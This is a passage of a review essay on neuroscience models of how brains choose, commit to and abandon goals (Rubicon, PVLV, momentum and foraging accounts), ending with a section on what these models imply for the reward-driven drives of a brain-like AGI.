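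This step is difficult to simulate. According to pkg.go.dev's *choose* (2025), if the cells that hold the goal excite themselves too weakly, the goal fades before the animal reaches the outcome. If they are too easily excited, they start holding a plan before the basal ganglia have approved it. The developers adjust the strengths by hand to avoid both problems.

### How acetylcholine marks the moment

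The circuit also needs a signal for when to choose. Without one, the ventral striatum might select a new goal while the rat is halfway down an arm, or learn from a moment when nothing happened. In Rubicon, acetylcholine provides this signal. The developers summarize its relation to dopamine as "ACh = time, DA = value".

The acetylcholine signal comes from the pedunculopontine nucleus, the brainstem area that also passes the amygdala's signals to the dopamine cells in PVLV. This nucleus should respond when any new cue appears and again when the outcome arrives. A new cue opens a short period in which the ventral striatum can select a goal. If it selects one, only the matrix cells for the chosen option store the tags that let them learn from dopamine at the outcome.

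An animal whose NoGo cells always outweighed its Go cells would never choose anything, so it would never get an outcome to learn from. The model therefore slightly strengthens the Go connections and slightly weakens the NoGo connections whenever acetylcholine signals an opportunity that the animal doesn't take. The developers set the strength of this adjustment at 0.005 and report that the model needs it.

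The timing signal has a flaw that the developers list as work still to do. Once the animal has chosen a goal, new cues should stop producing acetylcholine, or the animal will be easily distracted. The developers suggest that the cells holding the goal could inhibit the pedunculopontine nucleus, but the February 2025 version lacked that connection.

### Considering one plan at a time

Emery compared water and vegetables at the same moment. In the 2020 opinion article *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, O'Reilly argues that this can't work in general. If two plans are active together and the ACC signals a lot of effort, the other areas can't determine which plan the effort belongs to. Considering one plan at a time avoids this problem and lets the brain reuse the same cells, for example by using one representation of distance to judge each plan in turn.

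O'Reilly lists the 2014 model among those that already consider plans one at a time, although its published example shows two plans competing at once. Simultaneous competition worked for Emery because each landmark had its own ACC cell, but an animal can't have a ready-made cell for every plan it might need in an unfamiliar situation.

In O'Reilly's account, the cortex settles on one plan and the basal ganglia then accept or reject it. If NoGo wins, the cortex settles on another plan, and so on until Go wins or time runs out. *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making*, a 2019 preprint by Herd, Krueger and colleagues of a paper they published in 2021, simulates this cycle with four parts. In the cortex, the Proposer suggests a plan and the Predictor forecasts where it will lead and how good that would be. The Actor, in the basal ganglia, accepts or rejects the plan. After the choice, the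 Critic, a simplified PVLV system, supplies the dopamine signal that trains the Proposer and the Actor.

On each trial of an abstract task, the network received one of ten situations and one of four goals, and chose among five plans. Each plan led to a result, and each result always led to the same outcome. The network got a reward if the outcome matched its goal. It could reject up to five plans before the trial ended. Herd and his co-authors kept 4 of the 40 combinations of situation and goal out of training, to test the network on combinations it had never seen. Random choice succeeded about 32% of the time.

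| Version of the network | Correct on trained combinations | Correct on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 93.0% | 62.9% |
| Predicts result, outcome and value in a single step | 81.7% | 40.4% |
| Predicts only the value | 88.4% | 27.7% |
| Makes no prediction | 50.5% | 29.1% |

Only the full network did much better than chance on new combinations, even though the versions with a simpler Predictor had larger cortical layers to help them. The full network predicts in two steps, from plan to result and from result to outcome, so it can connect a result it knows to a goal it has never pursued in that situation. But the researchers built in these two steps, which matched how the task worked. They say that how a brain would find the right steps for itself remains an open question.

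The full network should have done nearly as well on new combinations as on trained ones, because a version without a Proposer, which considered plans in random order, scored 93.7% on the new ones. But the Proposer's first suggestion was right on 60.5% of trained combinations, so the Actor learned to accept first suggestions readily. It still tended to accept them on new combinations, where only 30.4% were right.

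Another simulation varied the balance between Go and NoGo. Three of the four outcomes earned a small reward of 0.2, and the fourth brought a punishment of 1 with a probability of 0.25. Strengthening NoGo made the network accept fewer plans of every kind, including bad ones. Accepting plans at random would earn 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 1, or about 0.09 per trial, so a very cautious network would miss out on reward by rejecting too many plans.

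The best evidence for considering options one at a time comes from Rich and Wallis (2016), who recorded from the OFC of monkeys choosing between two options. Cells represented one option strongly and the other barely, then switched, sometimes several times before a choice. The simulated network alternates in the same way, but its designers built that in. Alternatively, the monkeys might be comparing both options elsewhere in the brain while the OFC follows their attention. Herd and colleagues mention another set of recordings that seemed to show step-by-step decisions until other researchers fitted a parallel model to them.

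### The arm-maze simulation

Rubicon's developers test goal selection in the arm maze described earlier, using one network that combines most of these parts. The simulated rodent looks towards one arm at a time, so it also meets its options in sequence, and it has only the cue at the start of each arm to guide its choice. It can turn left, turn right, move forward or consume what it finds. The developers can vary the length and effort of each arm, and how likely and how large the outcome is. pkg.go.dev also describes open arms, where the animal can cross to a neighboring arm at any time, and closed arms, where it can change only at the start.

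The rodent's instinct is to keep turning in one direction until it sees a cue that matches its current need, then walk forward. The developers count how often the network selects an arm that doesn't match that need.

The developers posted their results in June 2024 as *Rubicon Choose Results*. Each maze had six arms, each with its own cue. The arms formed two groups that offered the same three outcomes, so each outcome was available in two arms. The developers ran each condition 25 times.

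The probability of reward had the strongest effect. The network reliably preferred the better arm when the worse arm delivered its outcome 80% of the time, and the result was similar at 90%. The developers attribute this to the amygdala's extinction cells, which learn from each missing reward and so weaken support for Go in the ventral striatum.

This explanation implies that the network should choose unreliable arms less often than their average reward justifies. An arm that always gives 0.8 of a drop has the same average as one that gives a full drop 80% of the time, but once the network has learned to predict 0.8, only the unreliable arm keeps causing dopamine dips. An experimenter could test this by offering rats both arms.

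The size of the effect is not a firm prediction, because the developers can change it by adjusting how strongly the extinction cells inhibit the acquisition cells. The maze tests only part of the theory, because every arm calls for the same plan, walking to the end. The network has to weigh costs and benefits but never has to work out a new way of getting something.

### One system or two competing ones

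Many researchers explain choice with two systems. A goal-directed system predicts an action's outcome, and a habit system repeats whatever has worked. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan modeled this as a competition between a model-based learner in the prefrontal cortex and a model-free one in the striatum, in which the more reliable learner takes control.

Herd and his co-authors replace the competition between two systems with one circuit in which prediction is an optional extra step. As the Proposer learns, its early suggestions improve and the network considers fewer plans, so it gets faster without a second system taking over. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* uses the same model to describe a gradual range from habitual to controlled behavior. In *Computational models of motivated frontal function*, O'Reilly, Russin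 and Herd also doubt that rodents look many steps ahead, and point out that even chess experts rely heavily on recognizing familiar patterns.

But the network's fast mode is not a habit by the usual test, which is whether an action persists after its outcome is devalued. The Proposer receives the current goal as an input, so its suggestion changes if the goal changes from food to water. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum makes overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again, whereas dorsomedial damage, as in the lesion studies above, makes rats insensitive to it. Separate habitual and goal-directed systems easily explain both results.

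O'Reilly and his co-authors accept that habits depend on the dorsolateral striatum. They explain the result with separate loops, each with its own part of the cortex and the basal ganglia. The loop for simple movements can produce habits on its own, or the loops that hold goals can guide it. This narrows their disagreement with Daw and his co-authors to whether the loops compete for control or the goal loops normally direct the movement loop. Brain scans that find signs of both kinds of learning in the striatum don't settle it, because either arrangement could produce a mixture.

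Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports experiments led by Rui Costa that identify the ACC as a key area for predicting what will happen after a particular action. That is closer to the job of Herd's Predictor than to the ACC's role in Rubicon, which is to hold the cost of a plan. Effort could be one of the things the ACC predicts, but the area would then represent much more than it does in Rubicon.

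### The orbitofrontal cortex as a map of the task

Robert Wilson, Niv and co-authors proposed a rival account of the OFC in 2014, in which it represents where the animal is in a task, especially when the animal can't see this directly. Suppose a monkey has to choose left and right on alternate trials. Both kinds of trial look the same, so the monkey needs to remember which kind it is on. According to their theory, the OFC represents the two kinds of trial separately, and an animal with OFC damage treats them as one situation.

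The idea that the OFC holds a map of the task explains many of the results that O'Reilly's group attributes to missing outcomes. Extinction, for example, becomes hard to learn because an animal with OFC damage can't tell periods with juice from periods without it. Such a map would usually include which outcome comes next, so the OFC cells for juice that PVLV requires could be part of it.

The two accounts make different predictions when two situations lead to the same outcome. In the arm maze, two arms with different cues both lead to water. If the OFC represents only the outcome, its activity should be nearly the same after either cue. If it represents a map, its activity should differ between the arms even when their length and probability of reward are equal. Recordings that show a mixture would be hard to reconcile with the division of the goal into five parts. They would be less of a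 problem for the selection process, which needs only some frontal area to represent the outcome.

### Can one gate coordinate so many areas?

In Rubicon, the mediodorsal thalamus locks in the outcome, cost, worth and plan together. The anatomy doesn't require this, since the OFC, ACC and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex each have their own loop through the basal ganglia and could each have their own gate. The group's earlier model of working memory used separate gates, which let it replace one item while keeping the others.

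The textbook also casts doubt on all-or-nothing gating in the part of the basal ganglia that controls movement. Go and NoGo cells for the same movement are usually active together, and recordings from the output cells show graded changes linked to particular muscles. The textbook concludes that this part of the basal ganglia adjusts many movements in parallel instead of picking one. It still describes a discrete gate for goals, even though it treats the circuit as basically the same throughout the basal ganglia.

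The frontal cortex might turn a graded signal into a discrete one. Cells that excite each other tend either to stay active or to fall silent, so a release of the thalamus that is just strong enough could lock in a plan completely. But each frontal area would have its own threshold, so a weak release might lock in the outcome without the plan. The animal would then want water but have no plan for getting it.

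*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* predicted that cells in the ventral striatum should be most active at the start and end of a task, when the animal adopts a goal and later drops it. In rats running a T-shaped maze, these cells fired briefly at the start and increasingly towards the end, while cells in the dorsal striatum fired along the way, especially where the rat had to turn. The early burst is consistent with the ventral cells acting as a gate for goals, but the later rise could just as well reflect the rat's growing expectation of reward, which the model assigns to patch cells in the same area.

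Recording from several frontal areas at once would test more directly whether they share one gate. If they do, sustained activity should begin in all of them at almost the same time, and silencing the mediodorsal thalamus at that moment should prevent it everywhere. If the gates are separate, the OFC should on some trials hold the outcome well before any plan appears.

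## Commitment to a goal, persistence and giving up

A thirsty rat that has chosen to climb towards water may tire on the way, pass some fruit, or find that the path is longer than it looked. According to the Rubicon theory, the rat is in a different state while climbing than it was while choosing, and in each state it calculates in a different way what is worth doing.

### Before and after the decision

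Heckhausen and Gollwitzer's 1987 theory divides goal pursuit at the moment of decision. Before deciding, a person is in a motivational state and compares possible goals. Afterwards, the person is in a volitional state and works on reaching the chosen goal. Caesar, for example, could weigh war against obedience until he crossed the Rubicon, after which he had to think about how to win.

In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly's group proposes that people weigh costs and benefits very carefully when choosing a goal, because progress towards it will dominate their sense of value once they start pursuing it. People therefore use different value functions, or rules for working out what an option is worth, when choosing a goal and when pursuing it. In his 2020 article, O'Reilly compares the pursuit of a goal to tunnel vision, which can make people neglect other needs.

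Computational Cognitive Neuroscience applies the Rubicon theory to every decision to start a coordinated plan, even one that lasts only seconds or minutes, although the theory's name suggests momentous decisions such as marriage. As evidence, the book points out that people feel at least slightly frustrated or disappointed whenever such a plan fails. Larger aims, such as writing a book, stay in the background and influence which short goal comes next. Gollwitzer calls these larger aims "wants" and the vaguer ones that precede them "wishes", and uses "willing" only for the goal a person is acting on.

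O'Reilly describes the two value functions in words. One simple way to write them down, with B for the benefit of reaching the goal and C for the cost still to come, is

value when choosing = B − 1.5C

value when engaged = B + F − C

The factor of 1.5 represents caution, and F is a bonus for finishing. Suppose filing a tax return has a benefit of 10, a cost of 8 and a finishing bonus of 2. Its value is −2 while the person is choosing, so they put it off. If a deadline forces them to start, the value becomes +4 and they carry on. With the same benefit and bonus, this person starts only tasks that cost less than about 6.7, but gives up only when the remaining cost exceeds 12.

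Philosophers similarly hold that it takes more evidence to make someone reconsider an intention than it took to form it, according to *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025; Jill O'Reilly, not Randall).

### The case for commitment

The textbook's argument starts with the problem of changing course. A standard TD model chooses each action separately, with some randomness, so small errors add up on a long route. If an animal has a 5% chance of wandering off at each of 20 steps, it will complete the route only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A plan that the frontal cortex holds throughout the route biases every step in the same direction.

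This is a good argument against drifting but a weaker one against switching on purpose, because an animal that leaves its path for something better may still gain more than the effort it loses.

An animal that makes a half-hearted attempt and fails can't learn whether the plan was bad or it didn't try hard enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that the animal begins with a 50% belief that its plan is good.

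| Effort | Good plan succeeds | Bad plan succeeds | Belief that the plan is good after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Half-hearted | 30% | 5% | 42% |

Failing after a full effort leaves the animal almost certain that it can't reach the goal, while failing after a half-hearted effort only slightly lowers its belief that it can. About seven half-hearted failures would lower that belief as much as one wholehearted failure, so weak attempts could be a more efficient way to learn if each uses less than a seventh of the resources.

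The learning premise also supports trying hard more than it supports sticking with a goal. A rat could climb a path as fast as it can and still leave it when it finds a stream. It would lose only the chance to learn whether the path led to water.

The textbook concludes that a learner should commit to its goals but limit the downsides of commitment. It should choose goals cautiously, because an engaged goal shuts out other opportunities, and keep them as short as possible, provided that each still ends in a result it can recognize. The textbook acknowledges that a goal only one action long would seem to turn the theory back into ordinary reinforcement learning. It argues that cautious selection, and comparing each outcome with the original expectation, would still lead to more strategic behavior over time.

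Rodents work for rewards in bouts with pauses between them, which the textbook cites as possible evidence for short periods of engagement. Pigeons in similar tasks don't show this pattern, and the textbook tentatively links the difference to more developed goal systems in rodents. Fatigue or distraction could also produce bouts, so the pattern doesn't show that rodents commit to goals.

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly give other reasons for commitment. Sticking to a goal saves the mental work of comparing the options again and lets other people plan around it. It also gives people something concrete to work towards when the real benefit is distant or abstract. A footballer may play for health and friendship, but during the match, scoring is a more useful goal.

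Commitment can also protect a decision from temptation. People often discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward r after a delay D is worth

V = r / (1 + kD)

where k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose a home-cooked dinner is worth 10, a take-out meal is worth 6 and is ready an hour earlier, and k is 1 per hour. Five hours before the take-out would be ready, the dinner is worth 10/7, or 1.43, and the take-out is worth 6/6, or 1. At the door of the take-out shop, the take-out is worth 6 and the dinner only 5. Someone who decides again at the door buys the take-out, while someone who committed in the morning goes home to cook. Here, commitment pays off even if the person learns nothing from the outcome.

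### Procrastination

If goals are hard to leave once engaged, people should be slow to engage them. O'Reilly uses this to explain procrastination. He argues that brains evolved in times of scarcity and so favor quick, safe rewards over distant, uncertain ones. Someone with a tax return to do therefore keeps picking easier tasks until the deadline forces them to start, and then finds it less unpleasant than expected.

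Hyperbolic discounting can explain the delay without a second value function, because the effort comes now and the benefit comes later, but it doesn't explain the pleasant surprise. Overestimating the effort could explain the surprise, but people should correct that mistake with experience, and Rubicon includes learning that would correct it. O'Reilly observes that people forget the lesson and dread the next such task just as much. Two value functions would explain this, because people are more cautious whenever they are choosing, even if they estimate the effort accurately.

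An experimenter could ask people to predict the effort of an unpleasant task they have done many times. If their predictions are accurate and they still put the task off, a forecasting error can't be the reason. If their predictions remain too high, poor memory for effort would be enough to explain both the delay and the surprise.

Some people instead do the harder task first, which psychologists call precrastination. O'Reilly suggests that they want to escape the dread of a task they can't avoid. This is plausible, but if dread can push people either towards a task or away from it, the theory is compatible with both orders, so neither order is strong evidence for it.

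### Sunk costs and better options

People often stay with a failing project because of the money, time or effort they have already put into it. These sunk costs shouldn't affect the decision, since they can't be recovered. A common explanation for this behavior is that people keep going to avoid a loss, because losses affect them more strongly than equal gains.

On that explanation, someone who has invested nothing should be free to change their mind. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe a test of this by Chu and Schulz, in which adults and children chose between two goals and saw the costs either before or after choosing. Those who saw the costs afterwards tended to keep their goal, although they had not yet spent anything on it. This supports the Rubicon theory, in which commitment starts with the choice.

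Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, tested how people respond when a better option appears while they are pursuing a goal. Thirty people played a game in which they filled fishing nets. On each trial, they saw how much octopus, crab and fish was available and chose one to add to the net. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so switching meant emptying it, and players earned a reward only for a full net. The amounts drifted from trial to trial, and each had a 10% chance of jumping sharply.

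The researchers compared the players with a model that simulated many possible future offers and picked the seafood likely to fill the net soonest. Players stayed with their current choice longer than the model did, and they grew more reluctant to switch as the net filled.

Switching could become worthwhile if the supply of the current seafood collapsed, which the researchers call frustration, or if another kind became plentiful, which they call temptation. As the net filled, both had less effect on players' choices, but the effect of temptation faded faster.

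Players' attention changed in a similar way. In a separate session, symbols for the three kinds of seafood flashed on the screen between choices, and players clicked where each had been. They were faster and more accurate for the symbol of the seafood they were collecting, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they pursued that goal. Players with a larger advantage for the current goal's symbol also tended to persist longer than they should have (a correlation of 0.50).

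In brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) rose between choices as the net filled. Players with a stronger signal showed more of both biases, with correlations of 0.46 for persistence and 0.48 for attention.

The researchers then gave the task to people with brain damage (26 according to the abstract, 23 according to the results). The vmPFC was the only region where damage predicted less over-persistence. The five patients with damage there needed on average 0.76 fewer trials per net than the other patients, and were about as fast as healthy people of the same age. Their choices were no more random than other people's.

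The fading effect of temptation counts as a broad prediction of Rubicon, because O'Reilly had described the tunnel vision of the engaged state four years earlier. Over-persistence doesn't count, because psychologists had been documenting it since the 1970s. The theory fits less well with how gradually the effect of temptation faded. If a person switches from one value function to another at the moment of commitment, temptation should lose much of its power as soon as the first fish goes into the net. The bonus for finishing could grow with progress, but O'Reilly gives no rule for how it would grow.

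The effect of the brain damage also fits Rubicon, which places the outcome and its value in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and the infralimbic cortex. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* (2026), a review, counts the medial OFC and the infralimbic cortex as part of the vmPFC, so damage to the vmPFC should weaken a person's commitment to a goal. Four or five patients are too few to show which part of the vmPFC matters.

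The patients' good scores don't count against the textbook's case for commitment, because the fishing game measures the drawbacks of commitment but not its main supposed benefit, which is learning about a plan from failed attempts. Players already knew how to fill a net, so they had nothing to learn about the plan when an attempt failed.

The scans raise a different problem for Rubicon, in which the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) represents the cost of the current plan. In the fishing game, ACC activity increased with the value of abandoning the goal. The ACC kept tracking the alternatives until the net was nearly full, while the ventral striatum gradually stopped tracking them. Part of the brain therefore seems to keep monitoring for better options after a person commits to a goal, and Rubicon doesn't include this function.

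### How progress builds persistence

In the fishing game, a player who switches loses everything in the net. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) let players switch freely without losing anything. Players tried to complete suits of seven cat, hat or car tokens. On each round they chose a card that might give them a token for one suit. In each block of 30 rounds, one suit was easier to collect. For example, it might produce a token 80% of the time and the other two 20%. The easy suit changed with each block.

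Players often had to choose between a nearly complete suit that had become hard to collect and an emptier one that was now easy to collect. They chose the nearly complete suit more often than a model that planned ahead did. They were also more likely to return to it after leaving it, which a simple reluctance to switch would not explain. They scored well below the planning model. In one experiment they scored only slightly better than a model that always collected the fullest suit, and in another they scored no better. When the researchers told players how unequal the odds were, without naming the best suit, players persisted less and scored higher, but still scored below the planning model.

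Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this with a quantity they call momentum, the product of progress and speed:

momentum = fraction of the goal completed × current rate of progress

Suppose the speed for each suit equals its chance of producing a token on each round.

| Suit | Tokens | Chance per round | Momentum | Expected rounds to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 of 7 | 20% | 0.57 × 0.2 = 0.11 | 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 |
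| Hat | 1 of 7 | 80% | 0.14 × 0.8 = 0.11 | 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 |

The suits have equal momentum, although the hat suit should take half as long to finish.

In the full model, the player doesn't know the speed and has to learn it. The value of a goal is Q = vm + b, where m is the fraction completed, v is the learned speed and b is a bias towards that goal. After each round, the player changes both v and b according to a TD error:

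δ = γQ(next) − Q(now)

v changes by αδm and b by αδ

If no token comes, Q(next) equals Q(now), so the error is only −(1 − γ)Q. With γ at 0.9 and a learning rate α of 0.4, which the researchers use in a simulation, one failed round lowers the value of the cat suit by 4%. A learner that tracked the chance of a token directly, at the same learning rate, would cut its estimate by 40%. Momentum therefore keeps a goal attractive for some time after its prospects have worsened.

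In the first experiment, the momentum model described 72% of players better than a rival model in which people learn the odds and tend to repeat their choices. That share fell to 58% when players knew how unequal the odds were, and the players whom the rival model described better scored higher. A planning model with poorly tuned learning could also reproduce the main patterns, so the researchers ran another experiment with suits of four, six and eight tokens. A player with 2 of 4 cats and a player with 6 of 8 cars both need two more tokens, but the car suit is 75% complete and the cat suit only 50%. When fitted to players' choices, the planning model favored the shortest suit in every condition. Players did not, and the momentum model matched their choices more closely, although it did not capture their slight dislike of the six-token suit.

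Rubicon lacks a formula for value in the engaged state and could use momentum as one. Players' habit of returning to an abandoned suit is harder to explain, because in Rubicon, giving up on a goal should make the animal less inclined to choose it next time. The theory could treat each card as a separate short goal and the suit as a background aim, so that switching suits doesn't count as giving up. But then the persistence in this experiment would come from background aims, which Rubicon describes only loosely, and not from engagement.

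In her doctoral thesis, *Building agency*, Aenugu (2027) distinguishes quitting a goal from interrupting it with the intention of coming back. She argues that people constantly interrupt their long-term goals but rarely quit them. A theory of commitment therefore also has to explain where the brain keeps a goal while it is interrupted.

### How the model gives up

The frontal areas that held the goal during selection keep holding it during pursuit, so the animal can compare what happens with what it expected. According to Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, the animal may give up if reaching the goal is taking longer than expected or has become less certain, or if the goal seems further away than before. Giving up causes a dopamine dip, which people experience as disappointment and which lowers the estimates that led to the choice of that goal.

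The textbook describes this comparison in words, without a formula for when to give up. The simplest rule would compare the benefit with the cost of finishing at the current pace. Suppose water is worth 1, and a rat expects to reach it in 10 steps that cost 0.05 each, for a net value of 0.5. If the path is slippery and the rat has covered only 40% of the distance after 10 steps, it needs 15 more at that pace. Those would cost 0.75, so it should continue. If it has covered only 30%, it needs about 23 more steps, costing about 1.17, so it should give up. Dopamine would then dip by about 0.5, because the rat expected a net gain of 0.5 and got no water.

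This rule does not include effort already spent, so a rat following it would never show the sunk-cost effect. Over-persistence must come from an additional factor, such as the finishing bonus or momentum. Past effort still matters for learning, because the rat should remember that the path was harder than it looked.

The dip also has to change the right decision. Because it comes when the rat gives up, a simple learning rule might discourage giving up. In the simulation, the tags in the ventral striatum described earlier should direct learning to the choice of goal instead. If they do this imperfectly, animals would learn to persist too long, which would be another explanation of over-persistence.

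Much of this mechanism still lacks detail. O'Reilly's 2020 article lists as open questions how the brain tracks progress and when a goal counts as complete, which could be at the first sight of food, at the first taste, or only after eating all of it. Rubicon's developers posted results on the choice between arms in *Rubicon Choose Results*, but these don't test when an animal stops partway down one.

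### Perseverance, perseveration and the habenula

An animal facing an unexpected difficulty can also try harder. The textbook calls this perseverance and says it can turn into perseveration if it goes on too long. In the slippery-path example, climbing on is perseverance at 40% of the distance and perseveration at 30%, so an observer who doesn't know the animal's prospects can't tell the two apart.

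Perseveration doesn't require strong motivation. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly cite a study in which people who scored higher for apathy were more likely to continue a sequence of actions after they should have stopped. Apathy may therefore involve a failure to monitor and change what one is doing, as well as a reluctance to start.

The textbook links the choice between trying harder and giving up to norepinephrine, a chemical messenger that a small brainstem nucleus called the locus coeruleus sends to much of the brain. It cites a 2005 theory by Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen. They proposed that brief bursts of activity in this nucleus help an animal stay on a task, while steady high activity makes it easier to disengage and explore.

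In 2019, Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and co-authors placed larval zebrafish in a virtual environment and withheld the visual motion that swimming normally produces. After tens of seconds of swimming without this feedback, the fish stopped for a similar length of time. Norepinephrine neurons responded to the failed attempts and gradually activated radial astrocytes, a type of support cell in the brain, which then suppressed swimming.

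The experiment supports the idea that animals add up evidence of failure before they stop. It doesn't support the specific comparison in Rubicon, because the fish could be comparing each swimming movement with the visual motion it should produce, without estimating a goal's benefit or cost. They also lack the frontal areas that hold goals in Rubicon.

According to the textbook, the lateral habenula is critical to the decision to give up. Sleezer, Post and Bulkin (2021) studied the habenula's role in balancing persistence and disengagement in a preprint later published in *Current Biology*. Neuroscience News' *Tiny Brain Area Controls Work for Rewards* summarizes the published version. Steady activity in the habenula was higher when animals had stopped seeking rewards, whether because they had had enough or because a reward had failed to arrive. Animals kept seeking rewards for longer when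 the researchers inhibited the habenula.

The inhibition result fits Rubicon well, since an animal with less habenula activity should find it harder to give up. The result for sated animals fits less well. An animal that stops because it is full hasn't failed, so there is no reason to expect a dopamine dip, and the published title calls the habenula's effect a "neutral valence brake". In PVLV, the habenula responds briefly when a reward fails to arrive, and the equations include no steady level of habenula activity that changes with engagement. The habenula may apply the brake after another area has compared progress with expectations.

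### Foraging and the cost of time

Foraging models explain giving up without assuming that animals have goals or commit to them. An animal eating berries from a bush should leave when it gets less food per minute there than it would on average elsewhere, counting travel time. That average is the opportunity cost of staying. These models are good at describing when animals leave a patch of food.

Extended goals usually pay only at the end, so a similar rule for them would use the reward per unit of time still to go:

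continue while B / T > ρ

where B is the reward for finishing, T is the expected time left and ρ is the average reward rate elsewhere. Suppose a completed suit in the token game is worth 10 points and the average elsewhere is 1 point per round. A player with 5 rounds left would earn 2 points per round and should continue, while one with 15 rounds left would earn 0.67 and should switch. The value of continuing rises as the goal gets closer, so much of the persistence that people show near the end of a task is simply sensible.

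This rule could also explain why frustration affects people more than temptation. An animal that compares its current goal with a stored average doesn't need to check every alternative, so it will respond faster to a collapse in that goal than to a sudden improvement in another. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly propose this kind of monitoring to address what they consider the main weakness of Rubicon models, the difficulty of explaining how a committed person ever abandons a goal.

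The foraging rule doesn't predict over-persistence when ρ is accurate, but someone who underestimates the average reward elsewhere, or who estimates T from past progress instead of current speed, would persist too long. The rule also doesn't explain why people stick to a goal they have just chosen and invested nothing in. A direct test would compare people who chose a goal themselves with people who received the same goal from the experimenter, keeping progress and prospects equal. The foraging rule predicts that both groups will quit at the same point, while Rubicon predicts that those who chose the goal will persist longer.

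Fatigue can also make people give up when neither the goal nor its alternatives have changed. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021) found that two hidden states of fatigue, which change over different timescales, both reduce people's willingness to work for a reward. Rubicon could include fatigue as a rising cost, but the animal would then learn from the dopamine dip after giving up that the goal is poor, even though it was only tired.

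The same problem arises when an animal leaves a goal because something better has turned up. In the foraging account, the old goal keeps its value, so the animal should choose it just as readily next time. In Rubicon as the textbook describes it, leaving counts as a failure, and the resulting dopamine dip should make the animal less willing to choose that goal again. An experimenter could test this by using extra food elsewhere to lure one group of rats off a path, leaving another group alone, and later comparing how readily the two groups choose the original path.

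## What these models imply for the drives of a brain-like AGI

Rubicon's simulated rodent looks for water when it is thirsty because its programmers gave it a thirst signal and made drinking rewarding. They could have rewarded something else, such as turning left. An engineer who built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, the same way would also have to decide what counts as a reward. For safety, it matters how far that decision would control what the machine did.

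### The learning and steering subsystems

*Two subsystems*, a post in Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that he revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which has to learn how to be useful, and a steering subsystem, which does not. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum. Its output is useless early in life and improves with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify what it does, such as raising goosebumps when the body is cold. It also sends the learning subsystem the signals that guide learning, including reward.

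According to Byrnes, squirrels and people learn different things mainly because their steering subsystems reward different things. In his simplified examples, squirrels are rewarded for burying nuts and people for gaining social status. Similarly, the same machine learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on the reward and data it gets.

The steering subsystem has its own sensory circuits. Mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird as a growing dark shape overhead and connects directly to a circuit that makes them run. Genes could not connect the running circuit to bird-detecting neurons in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and which of its neurons will respond to birds isn't fixed in advance. For the same reason, the steering subsystem can reward a sweet taste but can't directly reward getting out of debt, because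 only the learning subsystem has a concept of debt.

An AGI's designers would have the same problem. They would write the reward function before training, when the machine had not yet learned concepts such as honesty or human welfare, and they wouldn't know where in the network those concepts would end up.

### What Byrnes took from PVLV and what he changed

In 2021, Byrnes borrowed PVLV's explanation of expected rewards. He proposed that a loop through the ventral striatum and prefrontal cortex learns to predict the reward due in the next second or so, and that dopamine signals the actual reward minus this prediction. Like PVi, the loop predicts only this imminent reward, so Byrnes concluded that no part of the brain does TD learning. He also adopted the 2020 model's rule that extinction cells can learn only while the matching acquisition cells are active, and applied it to reactions such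 as flinching.

He no longer defends the reward-predicting loop. In 2023 he added a note that the 2021 account contained important errors, and his current theory includes a circuit in the striatum that estimates how good a thought is over a longer period. He describes this kind of circuit as closely related to TD learning. He still agrees with O'Reilly's group that brains compare plans one after another, and cites the simulation by Herd and colleagues in support.

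Apart from the argument about salt, Byrnes's theory differs from O'Reilly's in what the amygdala predicts. The PVLV amygdala predicts outcomes, such as water or a shock. In Byrnes's theory, hundreds or thousands of small predictors each forecast one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for tasting something sweet or releasing a stress hormone. Together, their predictions form a scorecard for the animal's current thought. The steering subsystem combines this scorecard with its own information about hunger and pain to evaluate the thought.

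The theories also explain persistence differently. In Rubicon, a gate locks in the goal, and the animal then values things by a different rule. Byrnes's theory has no such commitment step. A thought stays active and controls behavior if it scores well, and otherwise gives way to another. His example is a fish that is swimming home to its cave and notices the turning to a reef where it often feeds. It briefly thinks of going to the reef, then either turns or continues home with at most a twitch. It keeps heading for the cave only while that plan scores better than the alternatives it thinks of.

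O'Reilly's group emphasizes innate circuits that select and hold goals. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience presents Rubicon as an attempt to reverse engineer millions of years of evolution by building in these circuits, because trial and error alone would take too long in a complex world. Byrnes accepts that the learning subsystem has an innate wiring plan, but he thinks the choice of reward function matters most for safety.

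### From drives to goals

The claim that drives shape an AGI's goals without fixing them depends on three premises. The first is that designers choose the drives, as programmers did in every PVLV and Rubicon simulation by picking the outcomes and the needs. Byrnes thinks AGI designers would have less freedom, because some drives may be necessary for general intelligence.

| Kind of drive | Byrnes's examples | Would a brain-like AGI have it? |
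|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, hunger, fear of spiders | Only if researchers work out how they operate and developers include them |
| Drives that no animal has | Increasing a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes, by default |

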